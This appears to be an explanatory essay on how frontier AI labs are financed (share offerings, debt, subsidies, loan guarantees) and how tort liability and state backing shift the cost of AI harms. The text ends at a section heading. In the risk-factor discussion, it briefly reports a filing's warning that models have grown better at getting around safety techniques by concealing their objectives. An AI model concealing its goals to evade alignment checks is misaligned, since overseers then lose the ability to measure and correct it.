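# Market and State Funding of Frontier AI, and Liability Shields for Its Developers

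## Who pays for frontier AI and who pays for its harms

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company or institution that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. European Union law has a rough numerical version of this idea. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

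Frontier AI developers raise two questions of public policy. The first is who should fund them, and so lose the money if the venture fails. The second is who should pay when an AI system harms someone: the developer, the victim, an insurer or the taxpayer. The finance literature covers the first question and the legal literature covers the second, but both are about how much of a bad outcome falls on the people who chose to run the risk.

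The sums are large mainly because of compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run the models. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Those four can draw on other profitable businesses, unlike Anthropic, which sells little besides AI. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It has also committed to spend about $900.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*, 2026).

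Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, and one year's infrastructure bill would use up all of it, leaving nothing for salaries. That comparison is a bit unfair, since revenue grew 47% in that quarter alone. But future revenue is uncertain, and Anthropic is already committed to much of the bill. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that 70% by value of the company's $630 billion of computing contracts are non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Somebody has to supply money now against sales that may not come.

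### Where the money can come from

Suppose a baker wants to start delivering bread and needs a van.

A bakery owner's brother could give her $20,000 in return for equity, a share in the ownership of a company. If his share is a fifth, he gets a fifth of any profit the owners take out, however large, and if the bakery fails he loses only his $20,000. Investors bought equity when they paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic shares in November 2026, which Cirrone and Chu (2026) estimate in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* is enough to cover roughly one year of the company's compute costs. A share often carries votes as well as a claim on profit, though a company can separate the two. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by the founders' company, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no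 claim on profit. Investors, private or public, may therefore have much more or much less control than the amount they put in would suggest.

A bank could instead lend the baker $40,000. The baker would have to repay the loan with interest on fixed dates, however the bread sells. The bank gains nothing extra if the bakery becomes a national chain and loses badly if it closes, so lenders tend to care about possible losses, while shareholders care about possible gains. If the bank doubts the baker can repay, it may want someone else to guarantee the loan, as companies do for each other. The news site Forkast reported that specially created companies had borrowed $71 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, and that the chip designer Broadcom had promised to support the chips' later value on about $30 billion of that debt. The lenders could then rely on Broadcom's credit instead of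 Anthropic's. Long contracts that a company cannot cancel work much like debt, even where accounting rules do not class them as debt. EconoTimes reported that the European Central Bank put such commitments at large technology companies above $4 trillion.

The town could also put $10,000 toward the van and ask for nothing back, which is a subsidy. A $10,000 tax break has the same effect. Or the town could buy bread for school lunches, though government purchasing is harder to classify. If the town pays the going price for bread it wants, it is an ordinary customer, and the bakery still loses the contract if it bakes badly. But the town is also supporting the bakery if it pays double, or promises to buy ten years of bread so that the bank will lend.

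Market funding is money from private investors, lenders and customers who bear the loss if the venture fails. State backing is any government measure that gives a developer money or takes over part of its financial risk. The ten-year bread contract counts as state backing, even if the town calls it something else.

### How civil liability works

The baker now has her van, and her driver, reading a text message, hits a cyclist.

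A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which a court will grant a remedy, usually money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists at least three purposes of tort law: to compensate people for wrongful injuries, to deter harmful conduct, and to punish. Most US tort law is state law, and judges made much of it case by case.

The cyclist's most natural claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She has to prove each of several things:

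- **Duty.** The driver owed her some standard of conduct. Motorists owe reasonable care to other people on the road.
- **Breach.** He fell short of it, here by looking at his phone.
- **Injury.** She suffered harm of a kind that courts recognize, such as a broken leg or a wrecked bicycle. Courts are more reluctant about purely economic losses. The café that lost a morning's trade because police closed the street will probably get nothing. This limit matters for software, whose failures often cost people money without breaking anything.
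- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between the two was direct enough. If she swerved so suddenly that an attentive driver would have hit her as well, the phone did not cause the injury. And a defendant typically answers only for injuries that he could reasonably have anticipated.

If she succeeds, the court awards damages. Compensatory damages are meant to restore her to where she was before the injury, so they cover the hospital bill, the bicycle, and perhaps a sum for pain. In exceptional cases, the court adds punitive damages to punish egregious behavior. She can usually claim against the bakery as well as the driver, because an employer is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work.

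Reasonable care is hard to define, and common industry practice does not settle it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo put at risk without one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend itself merely by showing that it tests its models as lightly as its competitors do.

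These elements do not carry over easily to AI. One difficulty is foreseeability. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that companies often say they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision, which makes it hard for a victim to show that the company should have anticipated it. Another difficulty is misuse. A thief might take the van from outside the bakery, with the keys in it, and run someone over. American courts have divided on whether an owner in the baker's position caused the injury. The AI counterpart of the thief is a stranger who steals a model, or tricks one, to help make a weapon.

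Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took care. The most common example is product liability. If the driver was watching the road but the van's new brakes failed, the cyclist can sue the manufacturer without proving that anyone at the factory was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service, she must still show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. One justification for strict liability is that the seller is often better placed than an injured individual to bear the loss or insure against it.

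Cars played a large part in creating product liability law. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could generally sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. A history in Lawfare credits the early twentieth-century case *MacPherson v. Buick* with ending that restriction and opening manufacturers to negligence claims; strict liability came later. Whether AI is a "product" is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son after long exchanges with a chatbot, and the company argued that software is not a product. According to AI Standard of Care's *AI product liability*, a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument and let the strict liability claims go forward, without deciding whether the company was liable.

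Legal scholars disagree about which liability rule suits frontier AI. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* offers a qualified defense of negligence as the main rule, partly because it is flexible. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a page about an American Law Institute project, summarizes an opposing argument: many tort scholars think the opacity of AI will ordinarily make it infeasible to prove carelessness or a defect, and mainstream theory would then hold commercial distributors strictly liable. The choice of rule determines who pays when a developer has been careful and someone is hurt anyway, since under negligence the victim does.

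Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. If Congress passed a braking standard for vans and barred state lawsuits over any van that met it, the cyclist could lose her claim against the manufacturer even though her state's courts would have upheld it. Congress needs a constitutional basis for such a law, usually its power over interstate commerce. The law's wording determines whether it bars all state claims or only some.

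### Externality and moral hazard

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a baker's van wakes the street at five in the morning, the neighbors bear a cost, and neither the baker nor her customers compensate them. Externalities can also be good. If the baker clears snow from the road so the van can get out, everyone else gets a clear road for free.

Liability makes businesses bear some of the costs they would otherwise impose on others. If a baker's delivery driver breaks a cyclist's leg, tort law can make the baker pay for the injury, which gives her a reason to hire a better driver. Without tort law, the injury would be an externality. The harms that people fear most from frontier AI are also external, since they would fall largely on people who never dealt with the developer. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could, without appropriate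 safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. A baker whose insurance covers theft in full may stop locking the van.

Shifting a loss to someone else is not harmful in itself. Banks and insurers take on other people's losses as a business, but they charge for it, and they charge careless customers more when they can tell who is careless. This gives customers back some of their reason to be careful. The problem is worse when whoever bears the loss cannot set a price beforehand. The cyclist had no chance to charge the baker for the risk of riding past her van. Taxpayers could in principle charge for a guarantee, but the price would be a political decision.

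### Two scales

Funding for frontier AI ranges from wholly private to wholly public, and a developer's place on this scale is best judged by who loses money if the venture fails. A lab funded by private investors, lenders and customers is at the private end. Ordinary sales to government barely move it toward the public end, while subsidies, loan guarantees and state shareholdings move it further. At the public end, the state owns the lab outright.

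By this test, a loan guarantee is more public than it looks, because private lenders provide all the cash but the government takes the loss if the borrower defaults. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee for AI infrastructure in November 2025. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) recounts how, after swift criticism online, her suggestion became a vaguer one about the private sector and government each "playing their part."

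The second scale runs from full liability to none. Under full liability, a developer pays for all the harm it causes, even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Next come rules that protect developers that have met stated conditions, or that cap the damages they can owe, and then complete immunity. The scale measures what the developer pays, not what victims receive. If the government promises to pay a developer's damages, the developer is near the "none" end even though every victim is compensated.

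How a frontier AI lab is funded does not determine its liability for harms. Either a wholly private lab or a state-owned one could have immunity or owe full damages. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for example, caps the liability of private companies that operate American nuclear plants.

The scales do interact, as an example with invented numbers for the bakery illustrates. The baker is considering a one-hour delivery service, which has a 50% chance of succeeding and earning her $100,000 and a 50% chance of failing and losing her $60,000. Hurried driving also brings a 10% chance of a crash that does $400,000 of harm to other people. On average, the baker gains $50,000 − $30,000 = $20,000 and crashes cost other people $40,000, so the service produces a net loss of $20,000.

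| Arrangement | Baker | Taxpayers | Crash victims | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baker bears all losses | −$20,000 | 0 | 0 | −$20,000 |
| Town covers a flop | +$10,000 | −$30,000 | 0 | −$20,000 |
| Baker owes no crash damages | +$20,000 | 0 | −$40,000 | −$20,000 |
| Both protections | +$50,000 | −$30,000 | −$40,000 | −$20,000 |

A baker who bears her own losses drops the idea. With either protection she goes ahead. The service is as bad for the town as before, but somebody else is now paying for the bad part. In general, if *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *L* the loss from a flop, *q* the chance of a crash and *H* the harm it does, her average return is

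*pG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)*L* − *q*(1 − *s*)*H*

where *g* is the share of the business loss that the state takes over and *s* is the share of the harm that the law lets her avoid paying for. Raising *g* or *s* makes the same gamble look better to her, and with both at 1 all she has left to consider is *pG*.

The two protections differ in their effects, though. If a speed limiter costs $10,000 and halves the chance of a crash, preventing $20,000 of harm on average, a baker with a guarantee against flops still buys it because she would have to pay the damages, but a baker with immunity has no financial reason to.

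That difference shrinks if the town would never let the bakery close. A crash award large enough to ruin her would then end up with the taxpayers, and she would have something close to immunity without any change in the law of liability. This is the most direct way in which a decision about funding can undo a decision about liability. (A firm with no rescuer and too little money to pay its damages has a similar problem.)

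Public money is not always a mistake. Suppose the delivery service requires the baker to keep the road clear all winter, and that this is worth $30,000 to her neighbors. The service is now worth $10,000 to the town as a whole, but a baker who bears all her own losses will still turn it down, because she collects nothing for the clear road. Immunity from crash damages would get the service started, but it would remove her reason to buy the speed limiter. A flat payment of $25,000 for clearing the snow would also get it started, and she would still pay for the crashes.

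## Market funding: what investors reward and what they leave out

The case for leaving frontier AI to private money rests on four claims: investors who risk their own money judge projects better than officials do, firms that waste money fail, taxpayers lose nothing when they do, and power stays spread among many owners instead of collecting in the government. Frontier developers began selling shares to the public in 2026, so these claims can now be checked against some evidence.

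### The 2026 share offerings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), must publish a registration statement called Form S-1. It covers the company's finances, its governance and the risks of owning its shares. The company can first submit a confidential draft to regulators.

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26 and priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its proposed range. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) ranks the sale as the biggest IPO ever by initial proceeds. The shares now trade on Nasdaq.

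Anthropic's business is growing very fast and roughly breaking even on operations. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) collects the main figures from the press: revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $1.2 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $693 million. Over nine months, revenue was $33.24 billion and the net loss was $104 billion. Most of the net loss is an accounting effect of notes Anthropic had issued to raise money, which convert into shares. When the shares become more valuable, the company owes the noteholders something more valuable and must record the difference as a loss.

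*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, calls Anthropic profitable because the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half. Mowshowitz also counts $131 billion of cash on hand before the IPO. That cash plus the IPO proceeds is about three times the infrastructure bills due within a year, but less than a quarter of the company's total commitments.

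OpenAI has not listed, and now expects to do so in the first half of 2027. It filed a confidential draft in June, when its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). The public therefore has no list of risks from OpenAI to compare with Anthropic's, and the financial figures come from journalists. According to Financial Times figures relayed in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and had $13 billion in revenue.

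SpaceX, a rocket company with an AI division, went public in June. It initially raised $75 billion, and the total reached $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to sell more shares. The share price then "tanked" within weeks (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). SpaceX is a poor test of what investors think of AI, because its shareholders are also investing in its rocket and satellite businesses.

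### Do investors choose well, and do bad firms fail?

OpenAI's autumn fundraising supports the first claim. In September the company sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Too few investors agreed, so it lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had received about $11 billion by early December. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, repeats a financial adviser's remark to the Financial Times that not one wealthy client had shown interest. Many people who stood to lose their money considered how much cash the company needed and declined to invest. An official allocating a budget has less reason to examine that need so closely.

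Investors' estimates are rough, however. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports a first trade at $111.50 and a price of around $95 by mid-afternoon, a fall of roughly $300 billion in the company's market value in a few hours. A defender of markets can answer that a rough estimate is still better when it comes from people who stand to lose by being wrong, and that investors bear the losses from their own mistakes.

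That answer seems right but incomplete. Investors try to predict profit, and a project can be very profitable and bad for everyone else. The bakery's one-hour delivery service became such a project once the baker owed no damages for crashes. A defender could accept this and propose that investors pick the projects while courts and regulators put a price on the harm. The first claim then depends on how well courts and regulators do that.

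*Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?*, from the newsletter Investing in AI, argues that America is probably the only place where you could tell a room full of investors that you plan to displace OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps get the money. A government that owned part of both companies would have a reason to steer permits, land and contracts toward them, and to keep them in business after they had stopped being any good.

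A private investor can also fail with little disruption to the companies it funded. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, it owned about 8% of Anthropic. Its estate sold the stake to institutions in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and Anthropic kept operating.

A lab that is about to fail has an incentive to take risks with safety. Suppose it has three months of cash left and will close unless its next model is a hit, and that skipping the safety tests would raise the chance of a hit from 10% to 20%. The shareholders would want to skip them. If the model does something terrible, they lose a company that they were probably about to lose anyway. The threat of failure makes a firm careful with money, but it can also make the firm neglect safety when failure is close. Bank regulators deal with a similar problem by closing weak banks while they still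 have some money left. A government could do the same with labs, although this would require much more supervision than most supporters of market discipline have in mind.

The threat also has to be believable. Schneier and Sanders want the state to take over labs that the market rejects, but investors who expected a rescue on good terms would have less reason to be selective.

### Are taxpayers really off the hook?

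On paper, shareholders and lenders bear the losses, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, promised in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI. But it is unclear what a government would do if a very large number of people were about to lose money at once.

The Bank of England addressed that danger in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. It estimated that the largest cloud computing companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts this at around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data-center operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

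The Bank also put the total potential exposure of six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) at just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, stresses that this figure is a sum of existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, not a loss. The companies may well pay all of it on time. The Bank was concerned about the structure of the financing as well as its size, and called it "increasingly complex, circular and opaque."

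The bakery example can also show how circular financing works. A flour mill pays $50,000 for a share in the bakery, which spends the money on flour from the mill. The mill can now report $50,000 of sales, and it still owns the share. Then another investor buys into the bakery at a higher price, which implies that the mill's share is worth $80,000, so the mill reports a further $30,000 of profit. These accounts persuade a bank to lend the mill $200,000 for bigger silos, even though the bakery hasn't sold any bread yet.

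Suppliers have long financed their customers this way, and if the bread sells, everyone is fine. If it doesn't, the mill loses its best customer and the value of its share in the bakery in the same week. The bank thought it had lent to a solid mill, but whether it gets its money back depends on the bakery.

Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to the company, by Augment's count, and Google reportedly holds about 14% of it, according to The State of AI. Augment cites a Fortune report that roughly half of the two investors' recent AI profit gains came from raising the recorded value of their Anthropic stakes. Anthropic has also reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX, a competitor, about $1.25 billion a month for computing through 2029. Still, Anthropic took in $33 billion in nine months, so there is substantial customer demand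 for its products.

How much this threatens taxpayers depends on whether the losses would fall on shares or debt. American investors lost trillions of dollars when internet shares collapsed after 2000, and the government did not rescue the dot-coms. The crisis of 2008 began in mortgage debt, spread through lenders who had borrowed heavily, and ended in enormous bailouts. By this reasoning, selling shares was about the safest way for Anthropic to raise the money, from a taxpayer's point of view. The cloud companies' bonds are more worrying, and some of that borrowing pays for data centers that Anthropic has promised to use.

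### Who holds the power

Market funding keeps the labs separate from the government. In 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have replaced the managers who refused. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a "supply-chain risk" in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

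Ownership is also more widely spread than before. According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for ordinary investors. These investors share in the profits but have very little say, since the seven co-founders keep their narrow majority of the votes. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that AI could concentrate power and wealth "both within and between countries."

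Seven founders are arguably less frightening than a state, because rivals can take their customers and courts can overrule them. This argument is persuasive while several labs are roughly level, but would be much less so if one pulled far ahead.

### How harm to outsiders reaches a share price

A share is worth what its owner can expect from the company's future profits. Harm to a stranger lowers that value only if it reduces those profits. Victims can sue, regulators can fine the company or restrict what it sells, customers can leave, and a bad reputation can make it harder to hire people or borrow money.

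All of these miss some harms. Customers mostly leave over things that might happen to them. A bank that uses a model to write software has little commercial reason to switch because the same model helped a stranger attack a hospital abroad. Regulators act only on harms they have the power and evidence to address, and lawsuits face the difficulties described earlier with foreseeability, causation, and misuse by third parties.

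Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's S-1, a filing of roughly 300 pages. Because these pages are meant to describe what makes the shares risky, they present even very bad harms largely as costs to shareholders. Anthropic warns that AI systems could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention," that people could use its models for malware and attacks on infrastructure, and that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases. It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned.

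The company tells investors that liability for a catastrophic incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. The company would have to pay the uninsured part itself until it had nothing left. Shareholders can lose only their shares. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion and causes $5 trillion of harm, its shareholders leave at least $3.5 trillion of that harm out of their calculations.

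The price of an Anthropic share may contain very little information about the risk of human extinction. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, talks about this risk more than any other and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who agrees with him cannot protect herself by selling Anthropic and buying Walmart, because her Walmart shares would be worthless too if that happened.

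### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Some owners care about more than profit, and they can organize their company as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic is one under Delaware law, as is OpenAI's main operating company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes the benefit that Anthropic has to weigh against its shareholders' interests: "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity."

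The Delaware statute requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The company must also report to its shareholders on this at least every two years.

The statute does not say how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors satisfy their duty if a decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. They can hold back a model and give up revenue, and a shareholder who sued over the lost profit would probably lose. They can also release a model that many experts consider reckless, provided they considered the decision beforehand.

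Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The victim of a cyberattack can still bring an ordinary tort claim, but the public benefit doesn't give the directors any duty to her. This corporate form therefore protects directors who want to be careful but does little to make other directors act carefully.

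So it matters who chooses the directors. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company and which will be able to appoint a majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not much of a safety body. Analysts had trouble valuing the arrangement before the S-1 came out. PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and said the filing might move the score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard.

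### A lab that waits while its rival does not

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, have each finished a model. Alder's staff find a flaw that could help someone attack a power grid, and they need two months to fix it. That is a long delay because, as Schneier and Sanders point out, a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. Say Alder's model would earn $6 billion if released now and $4 billion if released after the fix, and the unfixed flaw has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of harm to outsiders.

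Waiting costs Alder $2 billion and prevents $5 billion of harm on average, so on these numbers Alder should wait. Whether its shareholders want it to depends on how much of the harm would come back to them. In the notation used for the bakery, waiting pays if

*q*(1 − *s*)*H* > *D*

where *q* is the chance of the harm, *H* its size, *s* the share of it that the company escapes for whatever reason, and *D* the profit lost by waiting. Here that means 5(1 − *s*) > 2, so the company has to expect to bear more than 40% of the harm, counting fines and lost customers as well as damages. If it expects to bear 10%, then waiting costs the shareholders $2 billion and saves them half a billion.

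Much of *D* comes from Birch signing up Alder's customers while Alder waits. If a rule made both labs fix such flaws before release, most customers would wait, and *D* might fall to $0.3 billion. Waiting would then pay even though Alder still expected to bear only 10% of the harm. A rule that binds both labs can therefore partly substitute for strong liability. It also prevents more harm than Alder waiting alone, because if Birch's model has the same flaw, Alder's impatient customers will switch to Birch and create the same danger there.

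Anthropic's position is similar. According to Mowshowitz, the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises without waiting for anyone else, but it wants any slowdown in frontier development to apply to the whole industry. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves AI.

A market might still reward Alder. Business customers may pay more for a model they trust. An investor who owns shares in both labs doesn't much mind which of them gets the customers, so for her *D* is closer to $0.3 billion even without a rule. Funds that track the whole stock market will increasingly be in this position as more labs go public, though in Anthropic's case the founders could outvote these funds.

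### How investors have reacted so far

The real cases are less clear-cut than Alder's. Perhaps the most encouraging is the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic lost federal business over limits on how its models could be used, then sold a record amount of stock nine months later. Investors will apparently accept a principle that costs a company business when its revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year. It is hard to know whether they would be as tolerant of a company that was growing more slowly, or of a delayed model.

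OpenAI's delayed listing is harder to interpret. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI's makers were moving irresponsibly, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "given everything happening with safety" going public then would be ill-advised. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, takes the fears seriously but wonders whether it is easier to talk about the apocalypse than about present concerns.

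She has some reason to. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported in June that OpenAI was considering the same delay to get a higher valuation, and that the news had hurt SoftBank, one of its main backers. The Financial Times' account of the later fundraising shortfall points to the valuation, the company's need for cash, and Anthropic's IPO price, which was well below the $2 trillion first expected. Because the shortfall came after Altman's remarks, one could still see it as a punishment for caution, but OpenAI was delaying a sale of shares, which is quite different from delaying a model.

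Investors paid more than Anthropic had first proposed, despite the S-1's warnings about existential risk. One would expect this whether they disbelieve the warnings or believe them but see nothing to gain by selling.

Investors react to slower growth. After news that Anthropic's revenue had risen by "only" 45% in the third quarter, prediction markets lowered the company's valuation by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz, who blames the slower growth on unpopular models and a strong competitor. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $60 billion. He thinks investors already knew about much of the trouble, so the full cost of the bad quarter was probably higher. A safety delay that slowed growth by as much might cost shareholders a similar amount, which is a lot to ask of them unless the harm it prevents would have cost them more.

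## Loan guarantees and other state support for private labs

Private investors will not fund every data center a lab wants, and a lab that runs short of money can ask the government for help. That help comes in five main forms.

### Five kinds of support

A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill if the company does something the government wants. Congress created the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit in 2022 for companies that build chip factories in the United States. It now covers 35% of the qualifying cost, so a company that spends $10 billion on a factory can get $3.5 billion back. The company gets the credit even if the factory never makes money, and taxpayers bear the cost. Official estimates of lost revenue include that cost, but Congress does not vote on it each year, and the total depends on how much companies build.

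Recipients do not have to repay a grant, and the budget shows it as ordinary spending. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* lists grants of up to $800 million for two early projects to build small nuclear reactors. The developers must pay part of the cost. If a project fails, taxpayers lose only the grant.

A loan guarantee is a government promise to repay a lender if the borrower does not. One supports a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The borrower gets a lower interest rate, the lender takes less risk, and taxpayers bear the loss if the borrower defaults. Guarantees once looked free because the government pays nothing when it signs one. Since 1990, federal law has required agencies to estimate the average loss in advance and record it as a cost, called the credit subsidy. For a new kind of project, this estimate may be little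 better than a guess. A direct government loan exposes taxpayers to the same loss and also requires them to supply the cash.

The government can also support a company by committing to buy its product for years ahead. In January 2026 the Department of Energy gave three companies contracts worth $900 million each to supply enriched uranium over the next decade. The sellers gain a dependable customer, which helps them borrow. Taxpayers get uranium in return, so they lose only if the government overpays or turns out not to need it. The budget shows the payments but not how much of them was a subsidy to the seller.

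An implicit guarantee is the expectation that the government would rescue a firm rather than let it fail, without having promised to. Before 2008, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed cheaply because investors expected a rescue, even though their bonds stated that the government did not guarantee them. The government took control of both in September 2008, and the Treasury put in about $190 billion, though it later received more than that in dividends. An implicit guarantee benefits shareholders and lenders for as long as people believe in it, but taxpayers bear the loss if a rescue comes, and the cost does not appear in any budget beforehand.

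### An invented data center

Suppose a company borrows the full $10 billion it needs to build a data center. The center returns $12 billion with probability 0.8 and $2 billion with probability 0.2, which is $10 billion on average. Lenders could safely earn 4% elsewhere, so they need to get back $10.4 billion on average.

Without a guarantee, the lenders collect only $2 billion if the center flops. The repayment *R* that they charge has to make up for this when it succeeds:

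0.8*R* + 0.2 × 2 = 10.4, so *R* = 12.5

The center never earns $12.5 billion, so nobody finances or builds it. This is the right result, because the money is worth $10.4 billion elsewhere and only $10 billion in the center.

Now suppose the government guarantees the loan. The lenders can't lose, so they accept 4% interest and require a repayment of $10.4 billion. If the center succeeds, the owner keeps $1.6 billion. If it fails, the owner gets nothing, so the owner's average gain is 0.8 × 1.6 = $1.28 billion. When the center fails, the government pays the $8.4 billion that the center cannot, for an average loss of 0.2 × 8.4 = $1.68 billion. The lenders do no better than they would elsewhere, so society as a whole loses $0.4 billion on average.

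A guarantee could still be justified if the center had benefits that its owner could not capture. Perhaps the owner has to strengthen the local grid, which is worth $1 billion to the grid's other users. The center is then worth $0.6 billion to society, so the government has a good reason to want it built. But a guarantee is an expensive way to get it built. A grant of $0.4 billion would be just enough for private lenders to fund the other $9.6 billion at a steep rate of interest, and those lenders would still have a reason to check the plans.

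A guarantee could also be justified if lenders are too pessimistic. If the true chance of success is 0.9, the center returns $11 billion on average and is worth building, but lenders who believe the chance is 0.8 will still refuse. The government can guarantee the loan without a subsidy by charging a fee. At 0.9, its average loss is $0.84 billion, and a fee of about $0.93 billion, payable if the center succeeds, would cover that and leave the owner a profit. This only works if officials judge the odds better than people who lend their own money. If the lenders were right about 0.8, the fee would have to be $2.1 billion, and the owner, with only $1.6 billion to pay it, would turn the guarantee down.

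A government that charges less than the full price can limit its losses in other ways. The table shows average gains and losses for the original center, in billions of dollars, assuming a 4% annual cost of capital for every party.

| Terms of the guarantee | Owner | State | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full guarantee, no fee | +1.28 | −1.68 | −0.40 |
| State covers 80% of the lenders' loss | +1.00 | −1.40 | −0.40 |
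| Owner pays $1.5bn if the center succeeds | +0.08 | −0.48 | −0.40 |
| Owner puts in $5bn of its own money | +0.24 | −0.64 | −0.40 |

All the extra terms save taxpayers money at the owner's expense, but the owner still builds the center, which wastes $0.4 billion.

Some of these terms also limit moral hazard. Suppose the owner could switch to a bolder design, which returns $14 billion with probability 0.6 and $1 billion with probability 0.4. This is a much worse project, with an average return of $8.8 billion. But under the full guarantee, it would give the owner 0.6 × (14 − 10.4) = $2.16 billion on average, so the owner would switch. The state's average loss would then rise to $3.76 billion.

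A flat fee does not prevent this, because the owner owes the same amount with either design. An owner with $5 billion of its own money at stake would keep the original design, because it would expect to gain $0.24 billion from it and only $0.08 billion from the bolder one. Making lenders share the loss can also work if they see the plans first, since they will charge more for the bolder design. With these numbers, though, they would have to bear more than about 60% of any loss for the owner to prefer the original. The government could instead charge a higher fee for the riskier design, but it would then have to tell the two designs apart, which the lenders stopped doing once the guarantee made their money safe.

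### OpenAI and the "backstop"

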